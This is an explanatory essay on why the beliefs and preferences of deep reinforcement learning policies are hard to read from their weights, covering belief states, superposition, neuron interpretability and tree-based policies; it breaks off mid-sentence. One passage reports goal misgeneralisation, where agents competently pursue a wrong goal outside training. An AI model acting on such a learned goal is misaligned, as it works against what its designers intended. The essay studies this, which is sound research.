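# What deep reinforcement learning policies believe and prefer, and why their weights do not show it

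## Policies, beliefs and preferences in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its choices earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes successes including a network that learned many Atari games from raw pixels and a program that beat elite players at Go. A trained network behaves as if it had beliefs and preferences, but nobody wrote these into it, and its weights do not list them. An engineer who has to trust or fix the network would want to know what they are.

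### The agent and its environment

In the standard description, the environment is in some state at each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent stands on either hard ground or sand and can move or stay at each step. If it tries to move from the hard ground, it reaches the sand with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips and remains where it was. The agent earns a reward of 1 for staying on the sand, where there is food, and nothing for anything else.

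A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The sensible policy here is to move when on the hard ground and stay when on the sand. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth, the value of staying on the sand forever is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The hard ground gives no reward, but it leads to the sand, so its value *v* satisfies *v* = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × *v*), which comes to about 8.8.

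The 8.8 depends on both how the world works (the 0.8) and what is rewarded (the 1). Slipperier ground and richer food could produce the same value, so nobody can tell from the value alone which combination produced it.

### Acting on a belief

The agent usually can't see the whole state, although we have assumed so far that it can. For example, a robot's camera covers only part of a room, and two corridors may look alike. The policy then has only observations to work from, so *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the history of observations. The latest observation is enough for acting optimally if each observation reveals the whole state, but otherwise the earlier ones matter too.

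Carrying the whole history about is clumsy. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a tidier arrangement, in which the agent keeps a belief state: a probability for each state the world might be in. They split the agent into a state estimator, which revises the belief after every action and observation, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. The revision is Bayes' rule. Let *b*(*s*) be the old probability of state *s*, let *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) be the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, and let *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) be the probability of then observing *o*. The new belief is

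*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum gives the probability that the action has taken the agent to each state. Multiplying by *O* gives more weight to the states that fit what the agent sees, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Their example is a row of four cells that look the same except for the third, which is the goal. The agent starts out equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. It tries to go east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for cell 1 and 0.45 each for cells 2 and 4. It tries east again, still does not see the goal, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is in cell 4, although every observation has been the same. If the agent computes its belief correctly, no further detail about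 the past would help it earn more reward.

Now take just two doors. A prize lies behind the left door with probability *p*, and otherwise behind the right. The agent receives one cue, which names the correct door 80% of the time, and then opens one door. Finding the prize on the left is worth 1 to the agent, and finding it on the right is worth *r*. The prize does not move between the cue and the choice, so the sum in the formula drops out, and after a cue for the left the probability of left is

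0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.5 this is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If *q* is the agent's probability, after the cue, that the prize is behind the left door, then opening that door brings an average reward of *q* and opening the right door brings *r*(1 − *q*). The agent therefore opens the left door when *q* exceeds *r*(1 − *q*). If *r* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, it follows the cue. If *r* = 5 instead, then after a cue for the left, the left door brings 0.8 on average and the right door brings 5 × 0.2 = 1. The agent opens the right door even though it thinks the prize is probably behind the left one, and this is rational because it values a prize on the right five times as much.

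The two-door example is a simplified version of the tiger problem that Kaelbling and colleagues use. In their version, a tiger waits behind one door and a reward of 10 behind the other, and opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. The agent may listen as often as it likes, for a penalty of 1 each time, with an 85% chance of hearing the tiger on the correct side. When the game goes on indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the door on the quieter side. An agent can follow this policy using a small diagram and a record of its current place in it, without storing any probabilities. The lead still amounts to a belief, because if both doors start out equally likely to hide the tiger, a lead of two corresponds to a probability of about 97% that the tiger is on the leading side. An agent's behavior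 can therefore imply a belief that it doesn't store as a number. The threshold of two also depends partly on the 100-point penalty, so even this simple controller mixes what the agent believes with what it prefers.

### What a policy network computes

A table with a row for every state is impractical when the state is a camera image, so in deep reinforcement learning a neural network, made of layers of units, computes the policy. Each unit multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, adds a bias, and applies a fixed function φ to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Its output is φ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …), where *b* here is the bias, the *w* are the weights and the *x* are the inputs. A unit's output on a particular input is its activation. After training, the weights and biases are fixed, but the activations change with every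 observation.

The last layer has one unit for each action. Its outputs are scores, which the softmax formula turns into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Santana calls these scores "action preferences", as textbooks do. The name can mislead, because a high score for the left door may come from either a firm belief that the prize is there or a preference for prizes on the left.

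A belief changes from moment to moment, so if a network holds one, the obvious place to look is its activations. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) trained networks with a memory to predict coming observations, then trained a separate classifier to recover the agent's position from the activations. In one test, the agent wandered at random through a square room, seeing only a small patch around itself. At first the classifier's output was spread over many positions. It narrowed to three neighbouring ones when the top wall came into view at step 32, and to one about 20 steps later. The activations therefore carried the uncertainty about the agent's position as well as a best guess. However, these networks were trained on prediction, and training on reward may not leave a belief that is as easy to recover.

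Training on reward goes as follows in REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method. The agent plays through an episode with its current weights and biases, which together make up a long list of numbers θ. For each action it took, the algorithm adds up the rewards that came afterwards, discounting the later ones; this total is the return, *G*. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to θ would most quickly raise the logarithm of that action's probability, and takes a step that way in proportion to the return:

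θ ← θ + α *G* ∇ ln π(*a* | *s*, θ)

Here α sets the size of the step and π(*a* | *s*, θ) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*. A large positive return makes the action much more likely next time, and a negative return makes it less likely. Practitioners usually subtract an estimate of the expected return from *G*, which makes learning less erratic.

Santana applies the rule to CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart strays too far, up to 500 steps. The policy has only eight weights, four for each action, which multiply the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Santana trained it 30 times, and each time the trained policy scored the full 500 when it always took the more likely action. None of the eight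 weights represents an estimate of gravity or the fact that a fallen pole is bad. The update rule has no term for either, only for actions, their probabilities and returns. In the two-door case, it can combine the agent's belief and preference into a single bias.

### Reward, preference and belief

The reward is a signal that the designer's program issues during training, and it may play no part afterwards. It is distinct from the agent's preference, though people often talk as if the two were the same. The preference is the ranking or weighting of outcomes that the trained policy's choices serve, and the belief is the probability on which the policy acts. In the two-door example, the reward is whatever the trainer gave for each prize, *r* is part of the agent's preference, and *p* and *q* are its beliefs.

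A reward may not match what the designer wants. Bista imagines drones that serve as flying base stations, with a reward that adds points for good service and subtracts points for energy use, collisions and breaches of safety limits. If the safety penalties are too weak, a policy may breach the limits even though its preferences match the reward exactly.

A policy can also learn a preference that differs from the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in new surroundings but use them for the wrong goal, such as an agent that still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place. This happens when some feature of the environment accompanies the reward throughout training but not afterwards. *CoinRun* (2023) states the idea formally. Let *R* be the reward that the designers intended. The agent's goal has misgeneralised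 if there is another reward, *R*′, such that the agent behaves as a maximiser of *R*′ both in training and in the new environments, but behaves as a maximiser of *R* would only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that in the new setting the policy must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, since otherwise it may simply be incompetent.

*R*′ summarises behaviour, and its definition does not require it to be represented anywhere inside the network. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the stronger assumption that goals are represented internally, either as an explicit learned model of reward or as an implicit representation that plays a similar role. Watching the agent is enough to identify a preference if the word means only a summary of behaviour, but identifying an internally represented goal requires looking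 inside the network.

Anyone who deploys a policy has a practical reason to want to know its belief and its preference separately. Suppose that the prize is equally often on either side, that the owner values both prizes alike, and that the agent always opens the left door, whatever the cue. The agent may have the wrong belief, *p* = 0.9. Even after a cue for the right, its probability for left is then 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, so with *r* = 1 it goes left. Or its belief may be accurate, *p* = 0.5, but it may care little for right-hand prizes, with *r* = 0.2. After a cue for the right, *q* is then 0.2, which is still more than 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so it goes left again.

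Nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them in this house. Yet the first will start to follow the cue if it learns how often the prize is really on each side. The second has nothing to learn about where prizes are, so the owner has to change what it values to make it follow the cue. The agents would also behave differently in a house where the prize is on the right nine times in ten, if both knew this. The agent with *r* = 1 would open the right door every time, while the agent with *r* = 0.2 would still open the left door whenever the cue pointed there.

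Fixing the wrong part of a policy can do harm as well as waste effort. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a policy that plans ahead with two learned models, one that predicts how the world changes and one that predicts the reward for each step. The paper argues that if the reward model is systematically wrong, a better world model could make matters worse, because the policy would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. This thought experiment is convenient because its policy keeps the two models separate, which an ordinary policy network does not do.

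Researchers have tried four ways around this problem. Some write the policy as a tree, a program or a short formula that a person can follow step by step. Others build the agent from explicit beliefs and preferences and have it compute its actions from them. A third group leaves the trained network as it is and tries to read its beliefs and goals from its activations and weights. A fourth uses only the agent's actions to infer the beliefs and preferences that would explain them.

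## How training spreads what a policy has learned over its weights and biases

A trained policy can be hard to interpret for two reasons. Training may merge a belief and a preference into a single number, their sum, and no tool can recover the two from that sum alone. Training may also spread one belief over thousands of numbers, each of which helps store other things too. Better tools could in principle recover a belief stored this way.

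### One bias for a belief and a preference

The two-door agent is small enough to show merging exactly. It opens the left door when *q* exceeds *r*(1 − *q*), which is the same as saying that the odds *q*/(1 − *q*) exceed *r*. Before the cue, the odds on the left door are *p*/(1 − *p*). A cue for the left multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a cue for the right divides them by 4. Let *c* be +1 for a left cue and −1 for a right cue. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the agent opens the left door when

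ln(0.8/0.2) × *c* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln *r* > 0

A single unit can apply this rule. The agent opens left when *w*·*c* + *b* is positive, where *w* = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 and *b* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln *r*. The weight *w* reflects how far the agent trusts the cue. The bias *b* combines the agent's belief about where the prize usually is with its preference between the prizes.

An agent that expects the prize on the left one time in six and values both prizes equally has a bias of ln(1/5) − ln 1 = −1.609. Another agent that thinks the two sides equally likely but values a right-hand prize five times as much has the same bias, since ln 1 − ln 5 = −1.609. For both agents, the total is 1.386 − 1.609 = −0.223 after a left cue and −2.996 after a right cue. Both totals are negative, so both agents always open the right-hand door.

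An engineer could read every number in either network correctly and still not know which agent it was. Many other pairs of beliefs and preferences produce the same bias. For example, an agent that expects the prize on the left nine times in ten, but values a prize on the right 45 times as much as one on the left, also has this bias. This is one case of a general result that a policy does not determine the preferences behind it.

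The size of *w* also doesn't reliably show how much the agent trusts the cue. The agent's choice depends only on the sign of the total, so doubling both *w* and *b* changes no decision. If the unit outputs a probability instead, larger values of *w* and *b* make the agent choose its favoured door more consistently, so a large *w* might mean that the agent trusts the cue strongly or only that it chooses consistently.

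Training on reward does nothing to keep the two ingredients of the bias apart. Suppose that the unit opens the left door with probability σ = 1/(1 + e^−(*wc* + *b*)), that REINFORCE trains it, and that the reward is 1 for a left-hand prize and *r* for a right-hand one. Averaged over many episodes, each cue pushes the total *wc* + *b* by an amount proportional to

σ(1 − σ) × [Pr(cue and prize left) − *r* × Pr(cue and prize right)]

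For a left cue the bracket is 0.8*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*)*r*. In a house where *p* = 1/6 and *r* = 1 this comes to −0.033, and in a house where *p* = 1/2 and *r* = 5 it comes to −0.1. For a right cue the brackets are −0.633 and −1.9. Each number for the second house is three times the number for the first. From any given weights, then, the average step has exactly the same direction in both houses and is three times as long in the second. An engineer who used a third of the learning rate there would get the same average updates. (Training would not stop at −1.609 in either house. Because the right door is always the better choice, it would go on making that choice more certain.)

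If the agent instead moved between houses where the prize's more likely side varied, and could see where earlier prizes had been, the network would have to estimate *p* as it went along to do well. Its activations might then represent that estimate separately. Training favours separating a belief from a preference only when the belief has to change while the preference stays the same.

### How one reward changes every weight

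Most policy networks have hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the outputs. Give the two-door agent three of them, of the kind that replaces negative totals with zero (a ReLU unit). Their outputs, each multiplied by an outgoing weight, add up to a score for the left door, and σ turns the score into a probability. Suppose that a left cue arrives and the score is 0.6, so that the agent opens the left door with probability 65%. It does so and finds a prize worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one REINFORCE step makes these changes:

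| Hidden unit | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution to score | Change in outgoing weight | Change in incoming weight and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.071 | +0.011 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.035 | −0.014 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.018 | +0.028 |

The bias on the score also rises, from zero to 0.035. The score is now 0.89 and the probability 71%. A single prize has changed all ten weights and biases, none by more than 0.071.

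This pattern follows from the chain rule. An outgoing weight changes in proportion to its unit's activation, and an incoming weight changes in proportion to the outgoing weight beyond it. Each weight or bias therefore changes according to how strongly it influenced the action. The update can't be limited to the weights and biases that concern left-hand prizes, because none of them has that role before training. A ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias do not change when its output is zero, and neither does any weight whose input is zero. But the next observation activates an overlapping set of units, so the same weights change again for a different reason. After millions of steps, each weight has accumulated small changes from all kinds of situations.

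A quantity that matters to the policy can therefore end up as a sum over many units. The bias of −1.609, for example, could be split among three hidden units that are always active and contribute −0.9, +0.4 and −1.109, and the agent would make the same choices. Anyone who looked only at the unit that contributes +0.4 would conclude that the policy leaned to the left.

In a distributed representation, many units help store each item, and each unit helps store many items. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the history of these representations in neural networks to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn them. By their account, the neurons in Hinton's networks still encoded features that a person could interpret. Spreading an item over many units therefore does not by itself make each unit meaningless.

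### Different weights for the same policy

Weights are also hard to compare because very different sets of them can compute exactly the same policy. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their weights and biases, does not change the network's output. The units in a layer of 64 can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways.

A ReLU unit can also be rescaled. Multiplying its incoming weights and its bias by a positive number *k* multiplies its output by *k*, and dividing its outgoing weights by *k* cancels the effect. In the example above, the third unit could have an activation of 5 instead of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.08 instead of 0.8. It would still contribute 0.4, so the size of a single weight does not show how much that weight matters.

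Because of these symmetries, two separately trained networks cannot be usefully compared number by number. The symmetries matter less when reading a single network, because reordering units does not mix their contents, and an engineer can fix the scale by convention, such as by giving every unit incoming weights of the same overall length. Merging is a bigger problem because no convention can restore the distinction it removes.

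### Storing more features than there are units

A network may have to keep track of more things than it has units. Suppose that a policy for some game has two hidden units, which here may take negative values, and three facts to register: a key is in view, an enemy is near, and the exit is open. It can give each fact its own pair of activations, 120 degrees apart when drawn as arrows on a plane:

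key (1, 0); enemy (−0.5, 0.87); exit (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the key is in view, the activations are (1, 0). A unit in the next layer can detect the key by multiplying the activations by the key's own pair and adding up the results, which gives 1. The same calculation with the enemy's pair or the exit's pair gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so only the key is detected, as it should be. If a key and an enemy appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The sums are then 0.5 for the key, 0.5 for the enemy and −1 for the exit, so the key and the enemy are correctly detected, but at half strength. If all three appear together, their pairs add up to (0, 0) and the next layer receives no signal.

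The scheme works as long as the facts are rarely true at the same time, but it makes individual units confusing. The first unit goes negative for two unrelated facts, a nearby enemy and an open exit. Researchers call this scheme superposition, and call a unit that responds to unrelated things polysemantic.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can find such arrangements on its own. Tiny networks were trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger networks have far more room because, although a space of *n* dimensions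 has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that superposition can help a close variant of the toy network reduce reconstruction error. Without superposition, the reduction grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, *d*. With superposition, a network that cubes its outputs can achieve a reduction that grows as *d*³, provided that there are enough features and each is rare enough. For ten units, that reduction is about a hundred times larger, ignoring constant factors. A purely linear network gains nothing from superposition because it cannot filter out the interference.

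In 2022 superposition looked like a good explanation of the polysemantic neurons that kept turning up in larger networks, and it shaped several years of work. Many researchers stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few of them active at a time. But Elhage and colleagues had thought it very unclear how far their toy results applied to real networks.

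The amount of superposition in a policy network probably depends on its task. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure superposition as the number of effective features per neuron. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, work out each feature's share of the total activation, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Five features with equal shares count as five, so in a layer of two neurons they would score 2.5. A feature that is almost never active adds very little. In networks they trained on algorithmic tasks, the score did not rise above 1, probably because the inputs were not sparse. The CartPole policy's inputs are not sparse either, since it receives all four measurements at every step. Superposition seems much more likely in a policy for a game with hundreds of kinds of object, few of which appear together.

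### Cleaner neurons than expected

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find a circuit in an image classifier that became a standard example of superposition. In that circuit, a car detector appeared to feed into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car among them. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and knows of no second published example.

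Cammarata also retrained that classifier, InceptionV1, with later improvements in architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had seemed interpretable, but in the retrained version 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than each responding to unrelated things, as superposition would predict.

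For language models, Cammarata's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. In these audits, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, about 90% of the halves had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing of functions came from neurons expanding what they detected during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The figures depend on what counts as a single function and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

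In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a model that routes each piece of text to a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Some neurons were still truly polysemantic.

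The small share of neurons that matters can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can follow a computation that large by hand, however clear each neuron is.

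In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written at the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output, as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both. When Shone and Dunlap tried to make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. So a language model's knowledge is still distributed over many neurons, but a person can often tell what those neurons represent.

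These studies examined language models and, in Cammarata's case, image classifiers, so they are not direct evidence about policies that learn by trial and error in an environment. Language models get some training on reward, but only after learning to predict enormous amounts of text, which requires them to distinguish many concepts. A policy that learns from a score alone has to distinguish only what affects the score. Its neurons might be simpler for that reason, or they might combine things that a person would want to keep separate. Spreading does occur in at least one policy network, trained to run mazes, where several redundant channels carry the position of the goal.

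Merging would remain even if every neuron had one clear function. The two-door unit only chooses between the left door and the right, and a researcher could predict its every output, but its bias would still be −1.609 for both agents.

### Whether any part of a network is a single belief

Philosophers were arguing about distributed storage long before anyone could inspect a large language model. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) begins with how people ordinarily explain one another. In one example, Alice goes to her office, wanting both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire would have been enough to take her there, but common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one did. It also allows that Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.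 On this view, beliefs and desires are separate states with meanings, which come and go one at a time and can each cause an action on one occasion and have no effect on another. Ramsey and colleagues call this view propositional modularity.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that does not seem to fit it. Network A has 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, which makes 73 weights and biases. Its inputs encode a short sentence, using eight digits for an animal and eight for what the animal has, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained it on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Its output was also correct for two sentences it was not trained on, high for "Cats have legs" and low for "Cats have scales".

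Every answer depends on many weights and hidden units, each of which helps to store many of the sentences. None of the 73 numbers stands for the proposition that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition about dogs and fur played a part in a given answer, although people ask that kind of question about Alice.

They also trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of memory model, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, the extra belief would be one extra node. Networks A and B differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra belief. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks that start from different random weights can differ throughout even after identical training, if only because their hidden units come out in a different order. A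 fairer test would be to continue training Network A on the new sentence and see which weights and biases changed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) do something similar in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compare each neuron of a language model before and after extra training, and can use the differences to find some of the behaviours that the training introduced.

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs, as common sense conceives them, do not exist. An engineer with a policy network can set aside the question about humans and consider only their claim that no separate part of the network is one belief. That claim depends on the premises that storage is widely distributed and that individual units have no meaning of their own. The recent work on language models supports the first premise but counts against the second.

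One objection that Ramsey and colleagues answer is that the network might store its propositions separately in some way that nobody has noticed yet. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, but a person who knew the system could still delete that sentence without changing the others. They concede that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to their critics to show that one is likely. Shone and Dunlap's findings are partial evidence for such a code, since they make the storage of a fact readable. But they do not show that one can remove a fact without affecting neighbouring facts, which would be expected to share neurons for related concepts.

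Another objection is that beliefs are in the activations instead of the weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and this pattern might be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last even when we aren't thinking about them. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it today, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time and loses it when the input changes. This reply works well for standing beliefs, such as how often the prize is on the left, but less well for beliefs about the present situation, which ought to change with every observation. The position that Guo and colleagues recovered from activations was one such belief about the present.

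A critic can answer the point about duration by saying that the belief is a disposition, the network's lasting tendency to produce that pattern when the sentence arrives, just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, but deny that they are separate causes. The same weights underlie all of them, so nobody can say that one disposition caused a particular answer and another did not. This matters to someone who wants to change one disposition and keep the rest. It may not matter much to someone who only wants to predict a policy, because a complete list of its dispositions would cover everything it will do.

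Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that even if Network A has no separate part for each proposition, the stored propositions could still have effects. Ruling this out would require showing that a representation must be a discrete part to be a cause, and Ramsey and colleagues offer no argument for that. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct effect on the body even though the chemical structure that realises it may be an arbitrary collection to a biochemist. Similarly, a network's learning history and connection strengths may explain its standing beliefs, and its current activations may explain the beliefs at work in a particular piece of behaviour.

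This seems right, but a belief can be a real cause even if an engineer cannot change it. Egan reports a more practical result by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, who described a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Distributed storage therefore does not rule out changing one belief at a time. Egan accepts that the way to do this for a given proposition may not be obvious, and in a policy network with millions of weights, finding it is most of the work.

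## The case for writing policies as trees, programs or simple formulas

An engineer who cannot find the beliefs in a network of millions of weights could instead use a simpler kind of policy, such as a tree of yes-or-no questions, a program a few lines long, or a formula with a handful of terms. This is called reparameterisation, because it expresses the policy through different adjustable quantities, which a person can interpret, such as thresholds on speed or distance.

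### A policy that is its own explanation

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) make the general argument for such models in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They object to training a black box, a model that nobody can follow, and then explaining it with a simpler model that imitates it, because the imitation may give similar outputs for different reasons. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary formula that predicts who will reoffend and influences bail and parole decisions across the United States. The news organisation ProPublica found that race was an important variable in an approximation of COMPAS, and concluded that race was important in COMPAS itself. Rudin and colleagues reply that this does not follow, and that nobody outside the company knows how COMPAS depends on race.

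A readable model avoids this problem because the steps that a person reads are the steps that produce the output. To get one, Rudin and colleagues would have training minimise

average error + *C* × penalty for being hard to understand

where *C* sets the price of complexity. If the penalty is the number of leaves in a tree and *C* is 0.01, an extra leaf has to remove more than one error in a hundred to be worth adding. They deny that this generally costs accuracy. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of those are likely to be simple. Much of their evidence comes from tables of data such as medical records, though, and a policy also has to cope with the situations that its own actions lead to.

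Researchers who apply the argument to policies have somewhat different aims. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, want an exact account of how the policy computed each action, rather than a separate explanation that may be only approximate. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, want policies in a language that people can read and software can check. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, mainly want safety, and use trees because a computer can prove properties of them.

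A policy that is easy to prove things about may still be hard for a person to understand. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) call a model simulatable if a person could work through it, and decomposable if each input, number and step makes sense on its own. They point out that a very deep tree is not simulatable, but a network with a few hidden units may be.

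### Copying a network into a tree

Trees are hard to train on reward. Bastani and colleagues found that an existing method for doing so failed even on CartPole. But a good tree may exist even if training on reward doesn't find it. Earlier work on compressing networks had suggested that large networks do better mainly because they are easier to train, and not because simpler models are unable to represent the same solution. Bastani and colleagues therefore train a network first and then copy its actions into a tree, which is a form of distillation. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats five steps:

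1. The current policy plays several episodes. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. For each state that comes up, VIPER records the action that the network would take.
3. It adds these records to those from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a training sample from the records, favouring states in which a mistake would be expensive.
5. It fits a new tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at whichever threshold best separates the actions.

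After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in testing.

The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to states that the network rarely reaches. A network that balances a pole well rarely lets it tilt far, so a recording of the network alone contains little about how to recover from a bad tilt. When the tree reaches such a state, VIPER runs the network on it and adds the network's chosen action to the data.

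The sampling in step 4 uses the network's own estimates of value. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward that the network expects after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *V*(*s*) be the total it expects from its own choice. Each state has the weight

*V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

which is the cost of the worst possible mistake there. Suppose that with the pole upright, pushing left is worth 98 and pushing right 97. The weight is 1. With the pole about to fall, the right push might be worth 90 and the wrong one 5, so the weight is 85 and VIPER is 85 times as likely to draw that state. A small tree cannot copy everything, and the weights make it copy the decisions that matter.

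Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show that counting disagreements with the network is not enough to judge a candidate policy. One candidate agrees with the network at almost every step but gets no reward, because it is wrong at the one step that decides the outcome. Another disagrees at a large share of steps but gets nearly the full reward.

If a network outputs action probabilities but no value estimates, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of *Q*. With two actions, a state where the network assigns them probabilities of 99% and 1% has a weight of ln 99, or about 4.6, and a state where it is evenly split has a weight of zero. This is a rough substitute, since a network can strongly favor one action even when the choice hardly matters.

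The resulting trees have fewer than 1,000 nodes, few enough for a computer to check. In a simplified version of the video game Pong, both the ball's motion and the tree's decisions follow linear formulas within each region, so the claim that the ball never gets past the paddle can be written as a long list of linear inequalities. A solver searched these for a counterexample and found one, and Bastani and colleagues fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. A person could follow any single decision, which takes about ten comparisons in a well-balanced tree, but could hardly keep the whole tree in mind.

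Distillation also depends on having a suitable network to copy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that if a tree approximates the network poorly, the distilled policy performs poorly. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) notes that VIPER must be able to consult the network throughout. Its method instead fits a linear policy to a fixed set of recorded episodes, giving more weight to choices where one action was much better than the others. The motivating example is a trading policy, for which the choice to buy or not matters little on most days and a great deal on a few.

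*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) classes VIPER's trees as surrogates, which are readable stand-ins for an opaque policy, rather than as policies that were understandable from the start. How much this matters depends on whether the engineer deploys the tree or the network. If the tree controls the machine, the engineer can read the policy directly, and any difference from the network affects only performance. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the tree is the kind of explanation that Rudin and colleagues distrust.

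### Training the tree itself

One way to avoid copying is to train a tree with gradients, as one would a network. But an ordinary tree changes its answer abruptly. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no decision, so the gradient is zero and training has no direction to follow.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, soften the splits. Each node computes

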